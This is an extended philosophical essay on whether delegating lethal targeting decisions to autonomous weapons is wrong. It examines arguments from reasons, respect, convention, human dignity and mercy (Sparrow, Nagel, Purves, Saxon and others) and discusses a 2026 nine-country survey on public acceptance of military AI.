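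It matters much more when the officer's description is vague. Suppose he enters "anyone acting in a hostile way" and a boy runs towards a checkpoint, shouting. Whether the boy is hostile in a sense that would make it permissible to shoot him is partly a moral question, and no one has answered it for him in advance. The annotators answered it for the people in their images, perhaps quickly and without agreeing with one another, and training extended their answers to the boy. So the classifier settles a question that a person would have had to decide for reasons. Descriptions that sound purely factual can raise the same difficulty. Sparrow notes that in many war zones men carry weapons as a matter of honour, so a rule to attack armed men leaves open which of them are fighters. He thinks the difficulty is smaller in places like the deep sea, where a weapon that hunts submarines will meet few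 civilians.

If settling and deciding are different, steps 3 and 4 no longer contradict each other, but step 2 is harder to defend. If "decide" means choosing for a reason, step 4 is false of the missile, which settles who dies but has no reasons. If "decide" only means settling, the missile does decide, but step 2 then also forbids the medic's coin toss. The argument is invalid if the word changes meaning between steps 2 and 4.

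A defender could avoid this by writing the reply about lotteries into step 2, so that it only forbids letting a mere instrument settle a question that someone ought to decide by weighing moral reasons. The medic could still toss her coin, and the triage rule would be permissible because the committee had already weighed those reasons. The hostility classifier would still be forbidden, and that seems a better result than condemning every machine or none. But the narrower version may not cover the man on the track. If the officer has already decided, for good reasons, that any man carrying a mortar there may be killed, the missile only has to find one. To condemn this strike too, the defender would have to argue that every killing raises a moral question that no one can settle in advance by describing the target.

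### Machines without reasons

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser offered roughly this kind of argument in 2015. *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015), a blog post that examines their work, sets it out in two premises: a machine can exercise moral judgment only if someone can codify that judgment, or reduce it to a complete list of principles, and nobody can. They rely for the second premise on philosophers such as John McDowell, who held that applying any moral code mechanically, however carefully it was drawn up, would seem wrong in some cases. Jonathan Dancy goes further and denies that general principles play any part in moral judgment.

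The blog post's main objection is to the premise about machines, since programmers don't have to write out moral principles if a machine can work out its own from a large set of examples. This objection looks stronger now than it did in 2015, because engineers build the most capable AI systems by training them rather than by giving them lists of rules. It is still an open question whether training could produce moral judgment or only a good imitation of it. In any case, the argument gives the delegation objection limited support. If no code covers every case, a machine that follows one will sometimes go wrong, which is a complaint about errors. It doesn't follow that the machine has gone wrong in a case that the code does cover. The man on the track looks like such a case, since he is armed and alone and shows no sign of surrender.

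Purves, Jenkins and Strawser also argue that even if a machine always did what a good soldier would do, it would not do it for the right reasons, because it doesn't act for reasons at all. As Skerker and colleagues explain the claim, acting for a reason requires mental states such as beliefs and desires, and these probably require consciousness. Just war theorists have long cared about the intentions with which people fight, not only about whom they kill.

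The three philosophers argue that reasons matter even when killing is lawful. They describe a soldier who hates an ethnic group and has long wanted to kill some of its members. When a neighbouring state populated mostly by that group invades his country, he joins the army. He attacks only enemy soldiers and follows the rules of war, but he kills every one of them out of hatred. Another soldier could have carried out the same killings without doing anything wrong. Most people would still think that something is wrong with what this man does, and that an army with a choice should send somebody else.

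A missile doesn't hate anyone, so they add a closer case, a sociopathic soldier who also kills only lawful targets but to whom moral considerations mean nothing. They accept that a few sociopaths will get into any army, but think it would be much worse for a state to adopt a policy of sending large numbers of them to war. In their view, deploying autonomous weapons is like adopting that policy.

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser reach a weaker conclusion than the delegation objection. They hold that there is always a serious reason against letting such machines make life-and-death decisions, but that other reasons can outweigh it, for instance if the machines make far fewer mistakes than soldiers do. In the blog post's example, a soldier with sound moral judgment attacks the wrong people 20 per cent of the time because he is slow and misreads the scene, while a machine without moral judgment does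 so 5 per cent of the time. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser could accept that an army should use the machine. The machine's better record makes no difference to the delegation objection as Pfaff states it.

They also accept the odd consequence that a mine that could tell soldiers from children would be open to an objection that doesn't apply to an ordinary mine. On their view, only the clever mine would choose whom to kill, and it would choose without the right reasons. They add that the clever mine might still be better overall, since it would spare the children. But the clever mine has no more reasons than the ordinary one. If choosing requires a reason, neither mine chooses. If choosing only means determining who dies, the clever mine perhaps does more of it, but it isn't obvious why sorting people correctly without reasons should be worse than not sorting them at all.

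The usual reply to the case of the hateful soldier is that a machine without reasons has no bad reasons either. Purves and Jenkins, two of the philosophers who came up with the case, later made this reply themselves in a paper with Skerker. They write that if most soldiers kill from evil motives, anyone who cares about motives should welcome machines that have none. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) goes further, arguing that a weapon which cannot act for the wrong reasons is morally preferable even to real soldiers, who are likely to act for the right reasons but can't guarantee it. On this view, a concern with reasons would favour soldiers over machines only if the soldiers were ideal.

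This reply works well against the case of the hateful soldier, because what is wrong there is the hatred, and a missile has none. But it doesn't address the officer who launches the missile. If he launches it because he hates the people on the other side, he kills out of hatred just as the soldier does. Using a missile removes only the motives, good or bad, of the soldier who would otherwise have carried out the attack.

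Madock uses an imaginary war to try to refute the argument from reasons and similar arguments. Two countries agree to fight only with autonomous weapons, in an area without civilians, and to respect the result. Madock thinks this war must be permissible because no one is hurt, but that these arguments would forbid it because the machines lack reasons. It's doubtful that the arguments would forbid it, since Purves, Jenkins and Strawser object to machines making life-and-death decisions about people, and the machines in Madock's war only destroy one another.

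The sociopath is a harder case to answer than the soldier who hates, because his only fault is that he doesn't care about the people he kills. But people may worry about him for reasons that don't apply to a missile, such as what he might do when nobody is watching. His indifference is also a failing because we expect human beings to care about the people they kill, whereas nobody expects this of a bullet. The comparison therefore assumes that the missile replaces the soldier rather than his bullet. If it replaces the bullet, the reasons that matter are the officer's, and he may have good ones in the autonomous case.

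## Respect as a relation between persons

An officer can have good reasons for killing the man on the track and still owe him something more personal. Nagel (1972) gave an influential account of what that might be in *War and Massacre*. He wrote during the Vietnam War, when few Americans seemed troubled by their own side's atrocities, and argued that some limits on how soldiers may fight have a moral basis beyond convention and usefulness.

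Nagel's central idea is that hostility is a relation between people. Anyone who attacks a person must justify the attack by something about that person, and the attack must suit that justification. Nagel writes that "whatever one does to another person intentionally must be aimed at him as a ...", someone with his own point of view. The attack should express an attitude towards him, not only towards the situation, and he should be able to see that it is meant for him.

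Two kinds of restriction follow. The first limits whom soldiers may attack. A baker in an enemy town has done nothing that makes an attack on him appropriate, even if his death would help frighten his government into surrender. The second limits what soldiers may do even to an enemy fighter. They may stop him, but they may not use a weapon designed to disfigure him, because his face is no threat to anyone. Nagel treats these restrictions as absolute, in the sense that a soldier shouldn't even begin to calculate whether breaking them would do more good than harm.

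Nagel asks what an attacker could say to his victim. A soldier who shoots a man throwing grenades can give the man a reason that concerns him. The airmen over Hiroshima could only have told the people below, "We are burning you to give the Japanese government an incentive to surrender." Even if the people had understood this reason, it would not have been about them.

The officer could tell the man on the track that he was targeted because he was an enemy fighter carrying a mortar. That reason is about him and holds in all four versions of the strike, so Nagel's principle seems at first to give no ground for objecting to the autonomous case in particular. Sparrow thought it did, because when a machine picks the target, there may be no person in the relation other than the target.

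### The missing relation

In *Robots and Respect*, Sparrow builds his argument on Nagel's principle. In steps, it runs roughly as follows.

1. Killing someone in war is permissible only if it is compatible with a relation of respect between the killer and the person killed.
2. To stand in that relation, the killer has to acknowledge the features that make this person open to attack, and the possibility that he has a right not to be attacked.
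3. When an autonomous weapon selects the target, nobody does this.
4. So the relation is missing, and the killing is disrespectful, however reliably the weapon tells combatants from civilians.

The first step must permit some killing, since otherwise the argument would amount to pacifism. Sparrow follows Nagel in thinking that one person can kill another and still recognise him as a fellow member of what Kant called the kingdom of ends, the community of rational beings who make moral laws and live under them. The second step explains how, using the rule that armies must distinguish combatants from civilians. The rule protects civilians, but Sparrow thinks that following it also respects combatants. A soldier who asks whether his target might be a civilian treats that person as someone who could have a right not to be shot, and so acknowledges his humanity even if he then shoots. An autonomous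 weapon may distinguish combatants from civilians more accurately than a soldier does, but when the weapon does this, Sparrow writes, "there is no one who decides" whether the target should live or die.

If this is right, Sparrow's argument supplies what the delegation objection did not get from Kant's rule, a connection between how we treat persons and what kind of thing makes the choice. Only a person can respect a person, so a mere instrument cannot supply the respect that a permissible killing requires. The argument also deals better with the medic and her coin, because she isn't hostile to either patient and considered both of them before she tossed it.

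The third step holds only if the weapon itself is the killer, which Sparrow doubts. He acknowledged to Ethics & International Affairs, the journal that published his article, that people disagree about what it means for a weapon to choose its targets. If the officer kills the man and the weapon is his tool, the relation that matters is between the officer and the man, and Sparrow concedes that it may well exist. If an officer can respect the unknown people he kills with a cruise missile or a mine, Sparrow sees no clear reason why he couldn't respect those he kills with an autonomous weapon.

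He adds that the comparison could instead make people think worse of missiles and mines. Many already feel uneasy about killing strangers from far away, and the Ottawa treaty prohibits antipersonnel mines. But just war theorists have not decisively rejected every weapon that kills unknown people without risk to its user, so it might be unfair to reject autonomous weapons for that reason.

Jenkins and Purves go further in their reply to Sparrow, also called *Robots and Respect*, and deny that autonomous weapons differ from accepted ones in the respect they convey. Ordinary artillery strongly supports their position. The gunners receive a grid reference and fire without ever seeing who is there, and the shell may kill the man with the mortar or his friend asleep under a tree. The autonomous missile, by contrast, would have flown past the man on the track if he had been carrying firewood. Anyone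 who thinks the missile breaks the relation of respect therefore has to explain why the shell doesn't.

One could answer that an artillery shell breaks this relation too. That position is consistent, but it is an objection to killing people one cannot see. It would have applied to a gunner in 1916, so it gives no special reason to object to machines that select targets.

People often show respect for others they cannot identify. A driver who slows down before a blind bend shows consideration for whoever may be behind it. The officer shows farmers similar consideration when he narrows his description so that no farmer will match it. A defender of Sparrow's original argument might reply that someone who kills on purpose ought to know whom he is killing, even if the driver needn't know whom he has avoided hitting. This reply has some appeal, but it also rules out the cruise missile.

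Pfaff, writing in The Strategy Bridge, thinks people maintain respect for those they kill to the extent that they still make the decision themselves or act on a decision-support system's output. He also points out that people can feel mercy, and so can choose not to kill someone they are permitted to kill. Suppose the man on the track puts down the mortar, sits on a wall and takes out a letter. He is still a combatant, and he hasn't surrendered. An officer watching the video might let him finish reading and then let him go, for no reason that the law recognises, but in the autonomous case nobody who could be moved by the letter is watching.

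This is a loss, and greater accuracy would not make up for it, but it is harder to show that the loss wrongs the man. If it is permissible for the officer to kill him, the man has no right to mercy, and an officer who watches him read and fires anyway has not obviously broken any duty to him. The gunners could not have shown him mercy either, since they never saw him.

### Why this man

Skerker, Purves and Jenkins object that Sparrow misreads Nagel's test. On their reading, the test concerns why the victim is a target, and a machine that discriminates well could pass it. The missile attacks the man because he has a mortar, and it would leave the baker alone. The bombing of Hiroshima fails the test, although people made every decision that led to it.

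The word "because" needs care here, since the officer acts for reasons but the missile doesn't. The officer ordered an attack on men carrying mortars because they are dangerous, and the missile struck this man rather than another because it detected his mortar. The feature that makes him open to attack therefore explains why he died. In many ordinary killings in war, nobody could claim a closer connection between the two.

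Sparrow could reply that Nagel asks for more than a suitable reason. The attack must also be aimed at the victim as a subject, so that he could recognise himself as its object. On a strict reading, the victim must grasp at the time that someone is attacking him and why. Every successful ambush would then be wrong, including the strike in the unaided case, where the man dies before he hears anything. Nagel can hardly have meant this, because he accepts ordinary combat. On a looser reading, it is enough that the victim would recognise himself in the reason if someone explained it. The autonomous case meets that requirement too, because the man, had he survived, would have had little trouble understanding why the missile targeted him.

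To use Nagel against autonomous weapons alone, Sparrow needs a reading that rules out the missile but allows the ambush. The best basis for one is probably Nagel's contrast between an attitude to the person and an attitude to the situation. An officer who draws a box on a map and types in three words may seem to have an attitude only to a situation, namely an area with enemies in it.

But people can have attitudes toward others whom they know only by a description. Suppose a grandmother leaves her piano to the first of her grandchildren to pass a music exam, and the first to pass is a girl born after her death. It seems natural to say the grandmother was generous to the girl, although she never knew the girl would exist. If people can be generous to someone in this way, it isn't obvious why they can't also be hostile to them, or show them the respect that ought to limit hostility.

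The comparison fails when the description is vague. In the earlier example of a weapon told to attack "anyone acting in a hostile way", a boy runs towards a checkpoint, shouting, and the weapon kills him. If his mother asks why, the officer can tell her that the classifier scored her son as hostile, but he cannot say what the boy did that made it right to shoot him, because nobody had decided that running and shouting were enough. Sparrow's complaint has considerable force here. The officer has no reason of the kind Nagel requires, or at best he has to make one up afterwards, whereas in the case of the man on the track he had the reason before he launched the missile.

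### Evil means

Sparrow answered Jenkins and Purves in *Robots as "Evil Means"?* (2016). The title refers to weapons that are *mala in se*, or evil in themselves, which are wrong to use whatever the target. Philosophers often defend this category by claiming that no one could use certain weapons while distinguishing combatants from civilians and keeping the harm in proportion. Sparrow thinks this defence fails. An army can lay antipersonnel mines around a base, then mark and fence off the area so that they threaten no passing civilian. And if the category depended on distinction and proportionality, it would add nothing to the rules that already require them.

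Sparrow finds it more persuasive to say that some weapons cause too much suffering. But this argument also fails because, as he noted in his first article, the laws of war let soldiers kill by means that leave their enemies dying of burns or bleeding to death in the mud. If neither accuracy nor suffering distinguishes the evil weapons, it is easier to see why he turns to respect, though that doesn't yet show that using an autonomous missile is less respectful than firing a shell.

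In the rejoinder, Sparrow also observes that anyone who would use any weapon if it did enough good doesn't really believe that some weapons are evil in themselves. But he admits that only the most hardline philosophers would refuse to use such a weapon no matter how many lives were at stake. He therefore suggests a more precise version of the charge, that using a weapon that is evil in itself is a moral tragedy even when it saves lives. Nagel had ended with a similar thought, that war may leave a person with no choice free of guilt.

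This claim is much weaker than the delegation objection. An ambulance driver who can reach a burning hospital only by driving over the bodies of dead soldiers should probably do it, and he would be right to hate doing it. If using an autonomous weapon is like that, an army might be justified in using one and still have something to regret.

*Robots and Respect Revisited*, a later essay by Sparrow, takes up the argument again. Its subtitle, *From Autonomous Weapon Systems to Autonomous Military Operations*, indicates a wider subject. This matters because the concession about the commander is easiest to accept for a single weapon. In the autonomous case, the officer chose the area and decided that men carrying mortars there should die. Suppose instead that software plans a whole offensive, chooses the kinds of target and assigns a weapon to each, and a general approves the plan because he wants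 the valley. The man on the track is then one of thousands of entries that nobody has read, and he is killed.

The general has an attitude to the valley, but hardly any to the man, even under a description. A general who sends a human army into the valley doesn't think about the man either, but a lieutenant below him decides to fire on men with mortars, and can give the man's family a reason if they want one. The automated offensive has no lieutenant to make that decision or explain it. The comparison with artillery doesn't answer this objection, because someone still has to choose where the guns fire and why. So the argument from a missing relation may work better against automated operations than against the weapon for which Sparrow devised it.

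### Respect as convention

Sparrow's second argument allows that the officer may stand in a relation to the man he kills, but holds that it may be a relation of disrespect. Sparrow notes that convention helps determine what respect requires, as Nagel accepted. For example, people's shared understandings affect what counts as humane treatment of a prisoner.

Sparrow's best illustration is the mistreatment of corpses. A soldier who mutilates a dead enemy causes him no suffering, yet he commits a war crime because of the contempt he expresses for the dead man and his humanity. What counts as mutilation may change over time, but the conviction that even an enemy's body deserves respect is deeper and changes much less easily. Sparrow thinks something similar is true of killing by robot. He cites a 2013 American opinion survey that found strong hostility to the idea, and takes it to mean that most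 people see such killing as expressing profound disrespect. In his view, exposing people to death by robot means treating them "like vermin".

Defenders of autonomous weapons can reply that a Hellfire missile kills in the same way whether it comes from an autonomous aircraft, a remotely piloted drone or a helicopter with a crew, so it cannot matter to the victim which of them fired it. Sparrow answers that the officer launches an autonomous aircraft, not a Hellfire. If the whole system is the officer's tool, it is also his weapon, and people may judge it as a means of killing. On this view, the victim could die the same death in every case but be insulted only when the missile comes from the autonomous aircraft.

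Sparrow appeals to convention to defend one of the limits on war, but only to establish what counts as disrespect. His argument is therefore compatible with Nagel's aim of showing that these limits are not merely conventional. Which words are insulting depends on the language, but insulting people can still be wrong in every language. Sparrow admits that using a treaty to add a weapon to the list of things evil in themselves is somewhat unsettling, since people are supposed to be able to recognise such evils without any law. He replies that the list has always been controversial, and that people once regarded chemical weapons as a legitimate way to fight.

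Sparrow treats public revulsion at a weapon as evidence of what killing with it expresses, much as gasps at a dinner party are evidence that a guest has said something rude. On his view, the wrong is done to the person killed, not to the people who are disgusted. One could object that revulsion is a weak reason to give up a weapon, especially one that might save lives. This is only half right as an objection to Sparrow, because he doesn't ask armies to give up a weapon to spare the public's feelings.

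Still, revulsion can fade, and so can the insult. In eighteenth-century England, judges sent the bodies of murderers to surgeons for dissection, partly to disgrace them. People now leave their bodies to medical schools, and nobody thinks the students dishonour them. Sparrow accepts that the same could happen with autonomous weapons. If armies adopt them and the public gets used to them, as it did to artillery and submarines, his argument will eventually lapse. He suspects that people will instead become more outraged, because they will want to preserve the distinction between humans and robots. But that is a prediction about how people will feel, and the delegation objection was supposed to show that using these weapons is wrong however people come to feel about them.

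It is also unclear whose conventions count. Herodotus tells of a Persian king who asked some Greeks what payment they would accept to eat their dead fathers, and then asked some Indians, whose custom was to eat theirs, what they would accept to burn them. Both groups were appalled. A Greek who burned an Indian's father would have insulted the family, although he would have honoured his own father in the same way. Whether being killed by the missile insults the man on the track may likewise depend on what his own people think of such a death, rather than on what the officer's fellow citizens think.

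### What people in nine countries accept

If shared understandings make killing by robot disrespectful, we should be able to find them. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a survey of 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, which the polling company Ipsos ran online between January and March 2026. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1, "not at all appropriate", to 7, "completely appropriate".

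Three of the uses were non-lethal, such as finding supply routes on satellite images, and three were lethal. In the first lethal use, which the researchers class as decision support, AI identifies possible targets for future air strikes. In the second, which they class as keeping a human in the loop, AI suggests attacks during combat. In the third, an AI-controlled defence system finds and destroys enemy units on the battlefield without human intervention. By the definitions used here, the first two are decision-support systems, since a human still has to act on the output.

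The table shows the mean rating for each lethal use. The last column comes from a separate question, on which people rated, again from 1 to 7, how much they agreed that using lethal autonomous weapons is morally unacceptable.

| Country | Identifies targets | Suggests attacks | Attacks without human intervention | Agreement that lethal autonomous weapons are unacceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 5.41 | 5.40 | 4.98 | 4.98 |
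| Finland | 4.93 | 4.58 | 4.22 | 5.43 |
| France | 5.03 | 4.93 | 4.42 | 5.39 |
| Germany | 4.92 | 4.80 | 4.15 | 5.65 |
| Italy | 5.04 | 4.93 | 4.65 | 5.73 |
| Spain | 5.22 | 5.12 | 4.87 | 5.71 |
| Taiwan | 5.38 | 5.28 | 5.06 | 5.36 |
| United Kingdom | 4.67 | 4.45 | 3.89 | 5.52 |
| United States | 4.85 | 4.83 | 4.31 | 5.15 |

Autonomous attack was rated lowest of the six uses in every country. Across the nine countries, the average rating was 5.05 for identifying targets, 4.92 for suggesting attacks, and 4.51 for attacking without human intervention. So people seem to care whether a human is involved in the decision to kill, as Sparrow would expect. But the mean for autonomous attack fell below the midpoint only in the United Kingdom, and respondents would be very unlikely to rate mutilating enemy corpses that favorably on average.

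The last column seems to support Sparrow much more than the others do. In every country, people on average agreed that using lethal autonomous weapons is morally unacceptable. They agreed even more strongly that machines should never decide about life and death without human control, with means from 5.49 in China to 6.17 in Germany. Yet in most of these countries, the same people on average rated a machine that kills without human intervention above the midpoint.

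The wording may explain part of this. The machine in the third use is called a defence system, which sounds less sinister than a lethal autonomous weapon, and "enemy units" might make people think of tanks rather than men. Some people also tend to agree with any statement in a survey. Or perhaps people hold a general principle against such machines but relax it when they picture their own soldiers under attack. Whichever explanation is right, the answers don't look like a settled convention.

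In all nine countries, respondents also disagreed with one another more about autonomous attack than about any of the other five uses. In France, 28.5 per cent of respondents said they could not assess any of the six uses, compared with 6.6 per cent in China. Jungherr and colleagues found that people who rated none of the six tended to be more opposed in principle to lethal autonomy, so the means in the table may slightly overstate public acceptance.

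Sparrow interprets hostility to these weapons as a judgement about respect, but the survey suggests that other attitudes matter too. People who objected in principle to lethal autonomy rated autonomous attack lower, but the best predictor of the rating was whether someone thought AI in general would benefit society. Its association with the rating was roughly four times as strong. Someone who expects AI to bring economic growth and help governments plan is more likely to accept an AI that kills, though those expectations seem a poor basis for judging whether a killing insults the person killed.

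None of the nine countries is an active war zone, and the sample leaves out Ukraine, Russia and Israel, where people may have more definite views about drones. If the conventions of the victim's own people matter most, those are some of the countries to survey. The survey also had no question about disrespect. Someone may call a weapon inappropriate because he expects it to shoot the wrong people, but Sparrow's argument is supposed to hold even when the weapon shoots the right ones. A better test would be to describe the man on the track and his death in each of the four versions, make clear that the decision was correct every time, and ask respondents whether he was insulted in any version.

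## Human dignity and being treated as an object

Many opponents of autonomous weapons argue, more simply than Sparrow does, that killing by machine violates human dignity. Ariadna Pop, a Swiss diplomat with a doctorate in philosophy, collected examples in a blog post for the International Committee of the Red Cross. Human Rights Watch held that letting "killer robots" make life-or-death decisions conflicts with human dignity. Christof Heyns, a former UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, wrote that using unmanned systems to deliver force in law enforcement violates the dignity of the people subjected to it. Pop found little explanation in these arguments of what "dignity" meant, and thought that people often used the word to end the conversation.

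The term "dignity" covers at least three complaints about letting an instrument decide whom to kill. The first is that the person killed is treated as an object, or as an entry in a data set. The second is that the person loses any chance of mercy, or of pleading with a fellow human. The third is that people who hand over such decisions injure their own dignity as thinking beings.

### Handled as an object

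Aaron Johnson and Sidney Axinn, whom Pop quotes, wrote that anyone who programs a robot to kill people treats "a rational being as if it were merely an object". Heyns spoke of death by algorithm and compared it to the way we get rid of pests. Ulgen argues similarly, drawing on Kant. *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law* (Saxon, 2016) describes a related argument by Peter Asaro, a leader of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. Asaro thinks people demean the value of life when they let a machine take one. In his view, someone about to lose their life deserves a valid reason, and a calculation can't replace a human review.

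In all these versions, the target is the person wronged. For the man on the track, the argument is roughly that a human who considers him can see that he has a life of his own and that killing him needs a justification. The missile only detects a shape that matches a description, and it would respond the same way to a well-made dummy. On this view, the officer who launched it has therefore agreed to have a man treated as a pattern.

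Neither the autonomous missile nor the laser-guided missile in the unaided case can tell the man from a dummy. The difference is that the officer looks at the man in the unaided case and never sees him in the autonomous one. The complaint that the man is reduced to data doesn't match that difference very closely. In the decision-support case the officer reads an entry that software compiled, and in the semi-autonomous case he finds the man himself. If the wrong is reducing someone to data, the decision-support strike is worse than the semi-autonomous one, though a human makes the decision in both.

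Being treated as data is not always an insult either. Hospital laboratory staff may know a patient only as a number on a tube and still take great care over her blood because they know someone is waiting for the result. They would insult her if they acted as though she were only a number. As with treating someone as a mere thing, whether the officer insults the man in this way depends on how and why he wrote the description.

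Pop asks what dignity would have to be for the objection to follow. For Kant it is an unconditional worth that people have because they can govern themselves by moral principles. Suppose dignity is a value of this general kind and comes from our ability to make our own choices. Killing someone against his will damages that ability as much with a rifle as with an autonomous missile. Pop concludes that dignity, understood as a value, gives no reason to single out autonomous weapons.

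This may be too quick, since one can disregard a value as well as destroy it. A man who burns an old love letter to keep from freezing and a man who wipes his boots with one both destroy it, but only the second shows that the letter means nothing to him. A defender could say that the autonomous strike is like wiping one's boots with the letter. She would then have to show that the officer disregards the targeted man's worth, which a conscientious officer does not do.

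Pop thinks the objection is stronger if dignity is a rank. The philosopher Jeremy Waldron holds that the modern idea of human dignity gives everyone something of the standing once reserved for nobles. On that view, a thing of lower rank that uses force on a human being fails to show him the deference he is due. Rank has affected how people wanted to die. In 1780 the Americans condemned a British officer, John André, as a spy. He asked George Washington to have him shot like a soldier instead of hanged, but Washington had him hanged. André's request is easy to understand, even though he would have died either way.

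Pop objects that if being killed by something of lower rank violates our dignity, then bacteria and viruses violate it too, which seems absurd. A defender can answer that only people owe one another deference. The insult would then come from the officer who sends a machine, whereas usually nobody sends a virus. This version of the complaint probably helps the delegation objection most, because it explains why the kind of thing that makes the choice could matter even when the choice is correct. But a bullet ranks as low as a missile, so the insult must lie in letting a low-ranking thing choose. It is then hard to see why the medic's coin doesn't insult the patient who loses the toss.

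### What the critics hit

One of Heyns's papers has the phrase "dying a dignified death" in its title. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who helped draft the Pentagon's first directive on autonomy, denies that war has any tradition of granting enemies such a death. Lawful weapons often kill soldiers horribly, as Sparrow also noted. This refutes the claim that an autonomous missile deprives the man on the track of a better death. It does not affect the argument from rank, in which the insult lies in how he was chosen.

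Deane-Peter Baker, a military ethicist, points out in *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons* (2018) that the victim cannot know what killed him. Daniel Lim adds in *Killer Robots and Human Dignity* (2019) that if dignity is subjective, it seems irrelevant whether a human or a machine applies the force. Both points count against the claim that the victim is humiliated, but much less against the view, which most defenders of dignity would hold, that he is wronged without knowing it.

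In *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity* (2019), Amanda Sharkey observes that other weapons offend dignity as much as autonomous ones do. Napalm is an obvious example. This doesn't defend autonomous weapons, because both kinds can be degrading. But anyone who wants to ban autonomous weapons solely because they offend dignity must either explain why armies may keep the others or be ready to ban those too.

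Saxon, replying to Asaro as a lawyer, points out that combatants have killed one another for millennia without giving reasons, and that humanitarian law (the law that governs how wars are fought) doesn't require any. It even permits attacks that will foreseeably kill some civilians, so long as their deaths are not excessive compared with the military gain, and those civilians are unlikely to learn the reason. Asaro could answer that a good reason must exist even if nobody tells the victim, but an officer who deploys an autonomous weapon has one too.

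Saxon also thinks that Asaro confuses losing one's life with losing one's dignity. Survivors told the Soviet journalist Vasily Grossman that living in Treblinka was many times worse than dying there. In one German camp, conditions were so bad that Soviet prisoners of war asked in writing to be shot. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia similarly held that murder is not in itself an outrage upon personal dignity, which is a separate crime. Saxon concludes that dignity depends on "how we are treated and why, not who or what is treating us". If he is right, this argument from dignity cannot support the delegation objection, which is about what is doing the treating.

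He goes too far if he means that the agent's identity never matters. Most people would rather have a nurse wash them than a curious neighbour, even if both did it in the same way. But we can explain that preference by the neighbour's motive, which comes under "why", and a machine has no motives.

In *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems and Respect for Human Dignity* (2022), Leonard Kahn argues that prohibitionism, his name for the view that dignity requires a ban on these weapons, faces serious obstacles, including that people disagree about what dignity is and find it hard to turn into usable rules. He proposes treating autonomous weapons and human dignity as compatible. Dignity would then limit how an army may use such a weapon. It might, for example, rule out "anyone acting in a hostile way" as a description of a target but allow "men carrying mortars", at least where farmers don't carry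 anything similar. This would constrain armies but still permit autonomous strikes.

### Mercy and the chance to appeal

When no human is watching, a man may lose the chance to surrender, to explain himself, or to be shown mercy. A weapon that can't recognise surrender may kill him unlawfully. A farmer who shouts that he is only carrying a pipe is protecting himself against a mistake. Showing mercy means giving up an attack one was entitled to make, so mercy is the only one of the three that a man could still lose if the weapon never made a mistake.

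Soldiers sometimes hold back when nothing obliges them to. After Confederate troops beat off a Union attack at Fredericksburg in December 1862, they declined to counter-attack the weakened Union divisions. Saxon cites an officer at the battle who later explained that they did not want more bloodshed. In 1871 a Prussian officer outside Paris had instructions to shoot at protesting civilians as a last resort. He did not want to give the order, so he went out and hit some of them with the flat of his sabre.

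The four versions of the strike differ in when, if ever, someone can show the man mercy. In the unaided and decision-support cases, the officer can divert the missile until the last few seconds. In the semi-autonomous case, he can spare the man only until launch. In the autonomous case, nobody can take pity on the man because nobody knows he is there. Unlike the complaint about data, the complaint about mercy therefore singles out the autonomous strike, the one that the delegation objection is meant to rule out.

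It is less clear that losing the chance of mercy wrongs him. Maciej Zając rejects a right to mercy in *No Right to Mercy* (2020), and it is hard to see how there could be one. If the man had a right to be spared, sparing him would be a duty rather than mercy.

A defender might claim a more modest right, to be in the hands of someone who could show mercy. A prisoner has no right to a pardon, but he would have a fair complaint if the governor's staff shredded his petition unread. This is a better argument, but the prisoner is already in the state's power, and the governor can read his petition in ten minutes at no risk. No army has promised its enemies that somebody will think about sparing each of them. If this right existed, artillery crews, minelayers and submariners would all have been violating it for more than a century. Perhaps they have been, but the fact that some soldiers are merciful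 is not enough to establish that.

Asaro has an argument that depends less on pity. He says algorithmic reviews are "locked in" and leave no room for moral growth, while a person can come to see things differently. An officer who has watched the track for three weeks may decide that he no longer wants to kill men who carry mortars for pay. With an autonomous weapon, he can still reach that conclusion and stop launching missiles, but he can't change his mind about this man between launch and impact.

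The discretion that lets an officer show mercy to a man because of a letter also lets him fire a second too early because a friend died yesterday. Lim, writing about emotion in general, doubts that soldiers always have, or use, the feelings that are supposed to distinguish them from machines, and he notes that feelings can stop a soldier from treating an enemy with respect. Someone who wanted to surrender might well prefer a machine that reliably recognised raised hands to a frightened nineteen-year-old soldier.

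Kevin Jon Heller, an international lawyer, built a wider critique on this kind of observation in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023). He argues that critics of autonomous weapons compare the machine with an imaginary soldier who perceives accurately, reasons well and isn't overcome by fear or anger. Citing decades of psychological research, he says real people are not much like this. Scholars were still debating his critique in 2025.

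Heller's critique is strong against predictions, such as that human soldiers will obey the law better or kill fewer people who could have been spared, but it doesn't refute a claim about what only humans can do. Mercy might require a person even if people seldom show it, just as it might be true that only the injured party can forgive an injury even if few injured people do. But the less often people show mercy, the less the chance of it is worth. If one officer in a thousand would have let the man go, he loses something by facing a missile instead, though not very much. An army could reasonably weigh that loss against the farmers who would survive if the missile made fewer mistakes than the officers.

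### The dignity of those who delegate

Saxon rejects Asaro's argument about the dead and argues instead that people violate "the human dignity of the living" when they delegate complex, value-based decisions to machines.

He starts from the idea that human beings need to exercise reason, and that they keep their autonomy and their value as persons partly by doing so. They therefore have to keep thinking for themselves in some fundamental areas of life. Autonomous weapons make this difficult in war because they speed up the fighting until there is no time to reflect. Soldiers who don't reflect on their own or other people's experience don't develop sound judgment, and they become less able to respect the rights of others. Even soldiers with good judgment can't use it if events move too fast for them to notice that they should step in.

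On this account, the officer is the one wronged, either by himself or by the army that gives him the weapon. The idea has a basis in Kant, whose formula covers the humanity in one's own person as well as in others. It may still sound callous. The man's widow would have every right to be angry if she heard that the trouble with the strike was its effect on the officer's development. Saxon could still be right, because an act can injure more than one person, but his argument can't show that the man on the track has a complaint.

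Saxon's worry is mainly about speed, so it doesn't fit the autonomous case particularly well either. Speed and autonomy often go together in weapons, but they don't have to. With an autonomous weapon, the officer may have all evening to draw his box on the map and worry about farmers, and he may think harder than he would while steering a missile with a laser. In the decision-support case, he might have a few seconds for each of several hundred names.

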